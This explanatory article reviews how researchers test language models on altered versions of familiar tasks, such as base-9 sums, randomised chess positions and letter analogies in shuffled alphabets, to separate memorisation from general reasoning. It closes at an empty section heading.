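# Testing language models on tasks unlike their training data: shuffled alphabets, changed rules and disguised problems

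## Why researchers change familiar tasks

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers and the public judge these models largely by their scores on tests, such as exam papers and programming exercises. A model with a high score may have learned a method that works on any problem of that kind, or it may have trained on so much similar material that it can answer without one. To find out which, researchers change one thing about a task the model does well, such as the number base in a sum or the order of the letters in an alphabet puzzle, and check whether the score drops.

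### Training and the trouble with test scores

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text, split into tokens that are often words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. Pre-training produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine it with example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some post-training produces reasoning models, which write long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ordinary models will also write one if the prompt asks them to think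 step by step.

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text correctly, whether by learning a method or by memorizing the answer. For example, a model can get better at predicting the 63 in "27 + 36 = 63" by learning to carry the one or by memorizing the line. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large training set could easily contain every two-digit sum many times. A model that gets all of these sums right might therefore be calculating the answers, recalling them, or doing some of each.

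Published tests are prone to contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list the usual ways this happens. Web crawlers collect the test files that the makers released. Teachers and bloggers post worked solutions. Collections of practice questions for post-training borrow from exams, and some developers add test items on purpose. Filters that delete exact matches still miss paraphrases.

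Base models sometimes reveal that they have memorized a test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a paper from November 2026, researchers showed base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and even reproduced the original misspelling "examble". This method recovered 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, from ERNIE and 9% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then marked every recited item as wrong and recomputed the averages over 20 tests. The DeepSeek model's average fell by 1.5 points, while ERNIE's fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among four models.

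On HumanEval alone, the same correction lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to under 4%. This surely understates what the model can do, because the correction gives no credit for problems that the model memorised but could also have solved. Reciting a problem shows that the model has seen it, but not how well the model would have done otherwise, which is what researchers want to know.

Even this much evidence is hard to get for most leading models, because their developers keep the training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and the companies did poorly on training data. Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test item, for instance from unusually high confidence in the item's exact wording. But *Obscuring Data Contamination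 Through Translation* (2026) reviews such methods and notes that these signals can be weak in modern models. Sometimes the makers of a test give up on it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) retires a coding test that the company had published eighteen months earlier, citing flawed test cases and leakage into training.

### New questions and new versions

An obvious remedy is to write questions that nobody has seen. Psychologists were doing this long before anyone had a language model to test. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), Jean Berko tested whether children learn rules for English word endings or memorise each word separately. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, so Berko used invented words such as "gutch", whose plural, "gutches", the children could not have memorised. In the best-known item, Berko showed each child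 a picture of a bird-like animal called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked the child to complete a sentence with the plural. 76% of the preschoolers and 97% of the first graders said "wugs".

In the same study, Berko also made a comparison closer to what researchers now do with language models. She asked children for the plurals of "glass", a real word, and "tass", an invented word that takes the same ending. Among first graders, 99% got "glasses" right and 39% got "tasses" right, so most of them knew the word "glasses" but had not yet learned the rule for forming it.

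Forming the plural of the made-up noun "wug" is a new instance of a known task, because the noun is new but the rule is the ordinary English one. Success on new instances is weaker evidence that a language model has learned a rule than that a child has, since the model has read so much more. A freshly written school mathematics problem may differ from a thousand older ones only in its names and numbers. It therefore matters how far a question is from anything in the training data. Researchers call a question out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in form, content or rules, and this is a matter of degree.

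Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions with three degrees of familiarity. A third were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, a third came from playing random legal moves from the start, and a third had pieces placed on random squares by a program. The rules for legal moves are the same in all three sets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the positions reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, although these include answers that did not follow chess notation, about 14% of Claude's total.

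Moderate reasoning effort reduced the average damage done by GPT-5's moves, as measured by a strong chess engine, by 77% on familiar positions and 65% on random ones. The model wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. Pleiss and colleagues concede that the random positions also differ from the familiar ones in other ways, including the pieces on the board and the tactics they allow, and that they had no human players for comparison. They therefore regard the illegal moves as their firmer result, because checking whether a move is legal is a bounded procedure that should not depend on having seen the position before.

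The other option is to keep the questions the same and change the task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general method and applied it to eleven tasks, from arithmetic to chess openings.

### The logic of a controlled change

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y$ under a set of background conditions $w$, which they call a world:

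$$y = f_w(x)$$

If $f$ is addition and $x$ is the pair 27 and 36, the world $w$ includes the number base. In base 10 the answer is 63. In base 9 it is 64, because 7 plus 6 is one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The input digits and the column-by-column procedure are the same in both bases, but in base 9 we carry at nine instead of ten.

The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text. Most addition in ordinary text is in base 10, so base-10 addition is the default task. Addition in base 9 is a variant task, meaning the same task with one condition deliberately changed. Many researchers call this a "counterfactual task". The experimenter describes the task $f$ and the world $w$ in the prompt, collects the model's answer $h(f, w, x)$ for an input $x$, and compares it with the correct answer $f_w(x)$. Repeating this for many inputs gives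 the model's accuracy in each world. The gap is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the variant, in percentage points.

A model that has learned a general procedure for adding should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, because the same procedure works in any base. If it has instead learned facts about base-10 sums, it should do much worse in base 9. Performance often falls only partway, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a mixture of transferable skill and dependence on the usual conditions.

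This reading rests on two assumptions. The first is that the variant is no harder in itself. Wu and colleagues tried to ensure this but admit that it is not always possible, or even well defined. Base 11 has an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. If the variant is harder, some of the gap comes from that difficulty and is not evidence of recall. More practical tests have the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two recent models on 89 familiar programming tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without scores from human programmers on both versions, nobody can tell how much of each drop is due to the altered tasks being slightly harder.

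Human scores help estimate how much of a model's drop comes from the variant being harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on a default task and 60% on the variant, while people score 85% and 80% on the same two tests. The model drops 30 points and people drop 5. If the people's drop is a fair estimate of how much harder the variant is, the other 25 points of the model's drop reflect something particular to the model, probably dependence on the default conditions.

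The gap between people's performance on the familiar and unfamiliar versions is only an estimate of the added difficulty, because people have also used base 10 all their lives and the gap partly reflects habit. It probably also depends on how much time they have. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure, but not necessarily with ample time to revise, though they did not test anyone.

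The second assumption is that the changed condition is rarer in training than the default, though not necessarily absent. Textbooks cover base 9, for example, and Wu and colleagues say they do not guarantee that their variants are new to the model. But programmers use base 16 every day, and a model could have learned base-16 sums as a separate body of facts, which would let it do well on the variant without a general procedure. Practice on the variant therefore shrinks the gap in performance, whereas extra difficulty, which violates the first assumption, inflates it. Because the training data is secret, researchers usually have to make an educated guess about how rare a condition is.

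A model may also score low because it didn't register the changed instruction. For example, a model told to work in base 9 might keep working in base 10. To rule this out, experimenters add a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the original and changed conditions. For base 9, the check asks for the next number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, so a model that answers "20" has understood the condition. If a model passes such checks but still gets the sums wrong, it is failing to do the task under the new condition. If it fails the checks, the low score is hard to interpret.

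Wu and colleagues relied on intuition to decide which checks counted as easier, and sometimes a check used a little of the skill being tested. In one check, they asked for item 4 of the string "qrstu" in an invented programming language that counts positions from 1, where Python counts from 0. The right answer is "t", and a model that still counts from 0 would answer "u", but the model has to evaluate a small piece of code to give either answer.

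### Kinds of change

Researchers have changed familiar tasks in many ways. These changes fall roughly into three kinds, based on how they affect the correct answer.

A change of form replaces symbols, names or spelling. For example, lifting a block might be called "glorp" in a puzzle about stacking blocks. The correct solution is the same except for the replaced words. A change of context alters the wording or adds irrelevant detail, such as the fact that some of the apples in a counting problem are bruised. The correct answer stays the same. A change of rules or causal structure alters how the task's world works, as when a sum is in base 9 or the question is what would happen to a pond in winter if ice sank. This usually changes the correct answer.

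A model that recites the usual answer will still be right after a change of context but will usually be wrong after a change of rules. A fall in the score after rewording alone is therefore rather surprising, but there is some evidence of it. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to describe the key people and things without naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7 points. Two models lost nearly 15 points and GPT-4o lost none. These figures are rough because there were only 100 questions, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage on wording it wrote itself. Working out what a description refers to also adds a step, so the assumption that both versions are equally difficult is shaky here as well.

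Some changes fit more than one category. Shuffling the alphabet resembles a change of form because it only rearranges symbols, but it can also change the correct answer. If the prompt states a new order in which *q* follows *c*, the answer to "what comes after *c*?" becomes *q*, and a model that has only memorised the usual sequence will get it wrong.

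## Letter puzzles in shuffled and invented alphabets

The main experiments with shuffled alphabets use short puzzles called letter-string analogies. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *ijk* in the same way. Most people answer *ijl*, because they see the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2022 three researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved more of these puzzles than university students did. Other groups then set the same kinds of puzzle in unfamiliar alphabets. The models did much worse, while people's scores on the simpler puzzles hardly changed.

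### Where the puzzles come from

The puzzles go back to *The Copycat Project* (1984), a memo in which the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter planned a program that would make analogies as people do. Hofstadter had spent years looking for the smallest setting in which the question of what makes a good analogy still arises, and settled on the alphabet. He compared it to the ideal gas of physics, which does not exist but captures the main behaviour of real gases. Only the order of the letters matters in these puzzles, not their shape, sound or meaning. The letter after another is its successor and the letter before it is its predecessor, but *a* has no predecessor and *z* has no successor. Hofstadter thought that because the puzzles involve so little outside knowledge, researchers could use them to test theories of analogy in a "pure, uncontaminated way".

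In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), Melanie Mitchell, who developed the program with Hofstadter, describes the answers people give. Someone could change *ijk* to *ijd* by the rule "replace the last letter with *d*", or leave it as *ijk* by the rule "replace every *c* with *d*", since it contains no *c*. Both rules fit the example, but almost everyone prefers *ijl*. In other puzzles the solver has to bend the rule. Given *iijjkk*, most people change the whole last pair and answer *iijjll*. Given *kji*, which runs backwards, most people change the first letter and answer *lji*, though some prefer *kjh*.

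Unlike 27 + 36, these puzzles don't have a single correct answer. Experimenters choose the answer that they think reflects the most abstract rule, which is usually also the most popular answer. They mark all other answers wrong, including *ijd*, which follows a different rule that also works.

The puzzles suit language models because they are all text and need hardly any knowledge except alphabetical order, which must be among the most familiar sequences in any training set. An experimenter can define a different order in one line of the prompt, and the rule "take the next letter" still applies.

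### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built their puzzles from six basic changes, or transformations:

| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | *abcd → abcde* |
| Successor | *abcd → abce* |
| Predecessor | *bcde → acde* |
| Remove a redundant letter | *abbcde → abcde* |
| Fix the sequence | *abcwe → abcde* |
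| Sort | *adcbe → abcde* |

In the simplest puzzles, the solver applies the change to another ordinary run of letters, such as *ijkl*. Harder puzzles have one to three complications, called generalisations. The string to be changed may use numbers (*1234*), repeat each letter (*iijjkkll*), be longer (*ijklmnop*), run backwards (*lkji*), have an irrelevant letter after each real one (*ixjxkxlx*) or go up in steps of two (*ikmo*). In one puzzle with three generalisations, the solver must work out what *xlxlxkxkxjxjxixi* should become if *abcd* becomes *abce*.

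Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released at about the same time as ChatGPT. GPT-3 did better overall, mostly because of the simplest puzzles. Its odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times the students' odds. If students solved half the puzzles, GPT-3 would solve about 64%. Each added generalisation cut GPT-3's odds by about half and the students' by about a third. The kinds of puzzle that students found hard also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7.

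GPT-3 also did well on puzzles that applied a letter pattern to ideas, such as what "cold cool warm" should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. Its scores fell when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern:" or wrote the puzzle as a full sentence, but they stayed within the students' range. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without direct training on them.

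This conclusion depends on the puzzles being new to the model, but people had been publishing letter-string analogies for almost forty years. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, quote Webb and colleagues conceding to their peer reviewers that a number of web pages discuss such problems. Hodel and West also asked ChatGPT for an example of a "copycat problem", and it gave some. They call this only circumstantial evidence, because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3.

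### One puzzle in two alphabets

In a successor puzzle in the ordinary alphabet, *abcd* becomes *abce*, and the solver must work out what *ijkl* becomes. Only the last letter has changed, from *d* to its successor *e*, so the natural rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, which gives *ijkm*. The "literal" alternative is to replace the last letter with *e*, which gives *ijke*.

A permuted alphabet has the ordinary letters in a new order. Hodel and West shuffled all 26, and their version starts like this:

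*x y l k w b f z t n j r q a* …

If *xylk* becomes *xylw* in this alphabet, what does *tnjr* become? Again only the last letter has changed, from *k* to *w*, and *w* comes directly after *k* in the list, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after *r* is *q*, so the answer is *tnjq*. The literal alternative is *tnjw*.

A solver who knows only the usual order will struggle to find the rule, because *k* and *w* are twelve letters apart in that order and the change doesn't look like a step to the next letter. A solver who works out the rule but then slips back into the usual order will answer *tnjs*. Both solvers could have got the ordinary version right.

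### Shuffled letters and invented symbols

To make the puzzles unfamiliar, Hodel and West used the permuted alphabet above and increased the step from one letter to two. If *xylk* becomes *xylb*, skipping *w*, then *tnjr* should become *tnja*. GPT-3 answered 50 puzzles of each of the six types. The researchers also tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington, who each attempted six puzzles in the original form, six with the larger step in the ordinary alphabet and six with the larger step in the permuted one.

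The students did about equally well on all three versions. With both changes in place, GPT-3 scored under 10% on four of the six types: extending a sequence, successor, predecessor and fixing a sequence. It did better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. Hodel and West note that the answers to these two types contain only letters already in the string, so the model never has to find a new one in the alphabet. Removing a repeated letter also doesn't depend on alphabetical order.

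Before Hodel and West tested any people, Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study, had objected that people would also find the new versions much harder. The students' steady scores contradict this. However, new participants tested with the same alphabet in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) did worse with steps of two than with steps of one.

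Hodel and West's comprehension check was also weak. They gave GPT-3 the permuted alphabet with the ordinary one-letter step, and it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except predecessor. They took this as proof that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet. But 30% is a low threshold, and a comprehension check should be much easier than the task. This one was the same task with one of the two changes removed. GPT-3 may have failed partly because it never properly processed the new order.

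In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024, journal version 2025), Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They made 28 shuffled alphabets, seven each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 letters moved, and nine alphabets of 10 or 15 non-letter symbols in a fixed order. They recruited 263 people online, gave each of them 14 puzzles, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of puzzle.

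On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level from the ordinary alphabet through the permuted ones to the symbols. All three models lost accuracy when letters moved and lost more with symbols. These are the average scores over all the alphabets:

| Added generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
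| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

GPT-3 looks almost as good as people in the second row, but the comparison favours GPT-3. OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could test it on symbol puzzles with a generalisation, so only the human average includes these puzzles, on which people's accuracy fell substantially. People, too, seem to rely on a familiar alphabet once a puzzle is complicated enough. With three generalisations, the alphabet made little difference to people or models, probably because their scores were already too low to fall much further.

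The clearest evidence therefore comes from the simplest puzzles, but there were only 40 simple symbol puzzles, covering only successor and predecessor changes, compared with 420 puzzles of all six types for each level of shuffling. Some of the lightly shuffled puzzles also weren't much of a test. In the paper's sample prompt, *b* and *u* have swapped places, and the solver has to change *ijkl* the way *aucd* changes to *auce*, which gives *ijkm* in either the shuffled or the normal alphabet.

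Whether GPT-3 outperforms people on these puzzles evidently depends a good deal on which people are tested. On the original puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 scored about as well for Lewis and Mitchell as it had for Webb and colleagues. But Lewis and Mitchell's online participants beat the UCLA students from the earlier study on the simplest puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell attribute this to differences in procedure or in who took part.

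### Did the models take in the new alphabet?

Lewis and Mitchell used much better comprehension checks. They showed the model an alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given letter. GPT-4 always identified the next letter correctly, and identified the previous one correctly 97% of the time when the question involved a letter that had moved. It made no mistakes with symbols. GPT-4 could clearly follow the new order, yet it solved only 45% of the simplest puzzles across all the alphabets.

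GPT-3.5 did less well. An earlier version of the study, Lewis and Mitchell's *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), reports its results on questions involving a letter that had moved. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly 87% of the time in alphabets with 20 letters moved, but only 49% in alphabets with two letters moved, though the second figure comes from only 28 questions. One explanation is that the model is more likely to fall back on the usual order when the alphabet is almost normal than when it is thoroughly scrambled.

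Lewis and Mitchell also read samples of the errors on simple puzzles, because a "wrong" answer can follow a sensible rule. The samples contained 184 errors from people and about 160 from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4. About 39% of the human errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. Many of these were literal answers, such as turning *efgh* into *efgj* after seeing *fghi* become *fghj*. People also found more inventive rules. In puzzles about fixing a sequence, for example, some noticed how many places the odd letter had moved along the alphabet and moved the matching letter by the same amount.

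The models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example. They added two letters instead of one, reversed the string, or used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Very few people made mistakes like these.

People would still outscore GPT-4 even with the alternative answers accepted. If the samples are representative, accepting them would raise people's scores on the simplest puzzles from 75% to about 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to about 57%.

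### Digit grids and stories

Webb and colleagues had a good answer to the worry about contamination, because one of their other tests was entirely new. They invented "digit matrices", text versions of the picture grids in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. Each has three rows of three cells, with the last cell blank. In a simple one, the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, so the answer is 6. Other grids repeat a digit, rearrange the same three digits in each row, or combine the digits from two cells in a third. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type.

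Lewis and Mitchell changed these grids in two ways. In one version they put the blank in a random cell, and in the other they replaced the digits with symbols. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and about 300 people, each of whom saw only one version:

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

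Both models beat people on the original grids, but their scores fell by about a third of the grid total when the blank moved. GPT-4 had no trouble finding the blank in a simple grid, getting all nine positions right when asked, while GPT-3.5 got six. The scores probably fell because a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as pre-training teaches it to do, but to fill a blank in the middle it must also use the cells that come after it. So although the original grids were new, they were in the form that suits a language model best.

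Symbols barely affected the models' performance on the grids, so unfamiliar characters alone were evidently not much of a problem for these models. Symbols had hurt them badly in the letter puzzles, probably because a model has to use an order there that it has just read in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell left out grids with rising or falling digits from the symbol version, because symbols have no natural order. To solve the remaining grids, a model only has to recognise which symbols are the same.

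Webb and colleagues had also used 18 published story problems, in which the solver chooses which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. In one problem, a mule called Julius suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to find out, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the better match, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad, wants to find out and can't afford them. In the other story, the events are much the same but their causes differ. Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, and only afterwards decides that they are probably boring.

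GPT-4 picked the right story 18 times out of 18 when it came first but 13 times out of 18 when it came second, although the order shouldn't matter. People were right 78% of the time in both cases. Lewis and Mitchell also rewrote the correct stories so that their sentences no longer ran parallel to those of the original. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. They acknowledge that with only 18 stories, it is hard to tell whether the rewording affected GPT-4 more than people.

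### Children, adults and four models

Hodel and West had objected to all comparisons with human scores, including their own. They argued that adults would probably beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason. It is more informative to ask whether a group's score changes when the alphabet does. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, published in April 2026, with 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school, 62 adults and four models. They ran each model about as many times as there were adults.

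Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the equivalent five in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of keyboard symbols. The puzzles were shorter than the earlier ones. In the first Latin puzzle, *ab* becomes *ac* and the solver has to change *gh*. Others used steps of two, predecessors or repeated letters. The scores were as follows, with the gap measured from Latin to symbols in percentage points:

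| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | −1 |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | −5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | 52 |

GPT-4o scored far higher than the children with the Latin alphabet but far lower with symbols. The children's scores rose slightly, which could be due to practice, since each alphabet used the same rules in the same order. The models could have benefited from practice too, because the researchers kept the earlier puzzles and answers in the conversation.

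Stevenson and colleagues then looked for the step where the models went wrong. They first showed each model an alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. The models did well when the distance was one place and worse when it was two. This could explain their trouble with puzzles that move two steps, but not their trouble with puzzles that use the preceding letter or symbol. Claude 3.5 did well on these questions in all three alphabets, even though its puzzle scores fell from each alphabet to the next.

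The next test kept the form of an analogy but used a single rule at a time. In the Latin alphabet, all four models could apply every rule. They could also repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which takes no knowledge of the order. With symbols, they all had trouble moving forward two places or moving back, and only some could reliably move forward one. This fits the digit-grid results and GPT-3's success at removing redundant letters. The models of this period could handle rules about sameness in new material, but often failed to infer and apply a rule about order when the order was new.

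Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models could not flexibly apply the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list to new characters. One of their follow-up tests supports a milder version of this claim. Computers store each character under a standard number, and the original list of symbols did not follow that numbering. When the researchers put the symbols in numerical order, Claude 3.5 rose from 40% to 72% on a smaller set of puzzles, matching its Greek score. Gemma 2 rose from 4% to 36%, Llama 3.1 gained only 8 points and GPT-4o stayed at 60%. Tables of characters in numerical order are common online, so at least two of the models may have improved because this order was in their training data.

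People and models also made different errors. Between 5% and 21% of each model's answers were literal, such as changing *gh* to *gc* because *ab* had become *ac*, but no adult or child gave such an answer. This is surprising because many of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study followed alternative rules, often literal ones. The shorter puzzles or the practice items may have steered people away from literal answers. Either way, literal answers don't reliably distinguish models from people. The published breakdown also combines all three alphabets, so we can't tell from it how much of the models' decline came from defensible literal answers.

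Children's mistakes tended to be further from the expected answer than GPT-4o's. Where the answer was *llnn*, for instance, three children wrote only *mm*, while six runs of GPT-4o gave *lmmn*. Some of the children may have given up on analogy and tried something else, whereas GPT-4o had got part of the way to the answer.

Stevenson and colleagues tried to test people and models the same way, but some differences remained. The models got a worked example that the people did not. People saw Greek letters, while the models got the letters' names spelled out ("alpha", "beta"), because the models could recite the alphabet in that form.

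The most important difference is that the models had to answer in at most 10 tokens, which is enough for a short answer but not for written working, such as copying out the alphabet and finding the right place in it. People could take their time and look back at the list as often as they liked. The low scores therefore show how well these models could answer immediately, but not whether they could have solved the puzzles step by step.

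Hodel and West, like Lewis and Mitchell, also asked for immediate answers. Lewis and Mitchell defended this choice because they were testing the claim that GPT-3 could solve new analogies straight away from a simple prompt. But every model in these three studies dates from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Webb and colleagues blamed the failures on difficulty counting places in the list rather than on difficulty with analogy. By November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi had reported in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* that GPT-5.4 solved 97% to 99% of puzzles in a shuffled alphabet.

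## Did the shuffled alphabet test reasoning or counting?

A solver given a shuffled alphabet can't rely on a memorised order and has to work from the list in the prompt. In a 2025 reply to their critics in *PNAS Nexus*, Webb and colleagues argued that the solver must therefore convert each letter into its position in the list, which takes precise counting, and that language models count badly. If they are right, GPT-4's low scores would come from an auxiliary demand (something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure) and would show little about whether the model can reason by analogy.

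### Giving GPT-4 a way to count

If counting is the obstacle, a model with help counting should be able to solve the puzzles. Webb and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-4 that can write and run short programs and read the output. They used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet and the same six types of puzzle, with steps of one or two letters. They recruited 99 people online for the one-step puzzles and 97 others for the two-step ones, and each person solved six.

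The alphabet includes the runs *k w b f z t* and *q a h v g m*. In one two-step puzzle, *qahv* becomes *qahm* and the solver has to change *kwbf* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the position of each letter, although the prompt had not mentioned code or positions. Counting from 0, as Python does, the code converted *qahv* to 12, 13, 14, 15 and *qahm* to 12, 13, 14, 17. The model identified that the last number had risen by two, wrote more code to move *f* forward two places, and correctly answered *kwbt*.

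Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. It did somewhat better when it could write a chain of thought first, but still significantly worse than people. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs. As a control, Webb and colleagues told the version that could run code not to do so, and it scored 22.5%. The improvement therefore came from running code and not from some other feature of that version.

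Contamination is an unlikely explanation. Hodel and West posted their puzzles in August 2023, and the training data for this GPT-4 ran to December, so the model could have seen them. In the 2024 preprint of their reply, Webb and colleagues therefore tested the model with code on a second shuffled alphabet of their own, and its accuracy barely changed. They also tested an older GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared, and without code it did about as badly as the newer one.

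The preprint lists the errors that GPT-4 made with code, from which we can work out how many puzzles of each type it solved:

| Type of puzzle | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Successor | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Predecessor | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a redundant letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

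That is 70 out of 120, or 58%. The sample was small because the researchers had to read and score the model's long answers by hand. With so few puzzles, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people in either direction.

The top row of the table fits the counting explanation well. In the nine two-step puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong, it did not use code to measure the step in the example and wrongly assumed a step of one. It did measure the step in the puzzle it got right.

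Code helped much less with puzzles that involved fixing or sorting a sequence. Lewis and Mitchell point out that converting letters into numbers helps most when the answer follows a familiar number pattern. But many of the answers marked wrong on the fixing and sorting puzzles followed another rule that fits the example. Suppose *xklyw* becomes *xylkw*, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, and the solver has to change *hrqaj* in the same way. The expected answer is *jrqah*, which is also in that order. A solver who saw only that the second and fourth letters had swapped places would answer *haqrj*.

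According to the journal version, 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell had found 39% for people and 22% for GPT-4 without code. Webb and colleagues take the similarity between 38% and 39% as a sign that GPT-4 with code makes errors like people's. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human errors came from a different set of puzzles and the share depends heavily on which types of puzzle a test includes. In the preprint, 22 of the 23 such errors by GPT-4 were on fixing or sorting puzzles.

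### Making the problem familiar again

The obvious objection to letting the model use code is that it replaces the unfamiliar order with a familiar one. Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet to take away the familiar order, but once the program has turned *qahv* into 12, 13, 14, 15, the problem becomes a simple number pattern. A language model has seen even more of those than of alphabet puzzles.

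Webb and colleagues accept that the model converted the puzzles into a familiar form, but they argue that people do this too. Psychologists call it re-representation. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) describes this as changing how a concept is encoded so that it can be matched with something in another domain, and treats it as one of the challenging parts of human analogy. Someone solving a shuffled puzzle on paper might well write a number under each letter. Webb and colleagues cite the Gestalt psychologists of the first half of the twentieth century, who emphasised that people often solve a problem by finding a new way to see it. They also stress that GPT-4 received only the unfamiliar version and produced the conversion itself.

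This is good evidence against the claim that the model was merely repeating solutions from its training data, because GPT-4 had to see that positions would help, write a program to find them, and work out a rule from the result. But looking up an item's position in a list is one of the most routine programming tasks, so the model could have learned to number list items without learning much about order in general. The experiment shows that GPT-4 and a code interpreter together could solve many of these puzzles, but not that GPT-4 could recognise a relation in an order it had just read.

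Stevenson and colleagues use the same result as evidence against the models, noting that GPT-4 needed code to handle a new alphabet, whereas children solve such puzzles without it. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, also lists re-representation, retrieval and abstraction among the weaknesses that Lewis and Mitchell's experiments suggest. These interpretations are compatible with Webb and colleagues' data, because a model that can re-represent a puzzle by writing a program may still be unable to do so when it must answer immediately.

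Lewis and Mitchell's more basic objection is that nobody needs positions to solve these puzzles. A solver only needs to know what "next" and "previous" mean in the list, not that *b* is its sixth letter. They quote Hofstadter and Mitchell's principle, set when they designed the puzzles, that problems "should not depend on arithmetical facts about letters".

### Finding a neighbour and measuring a distance

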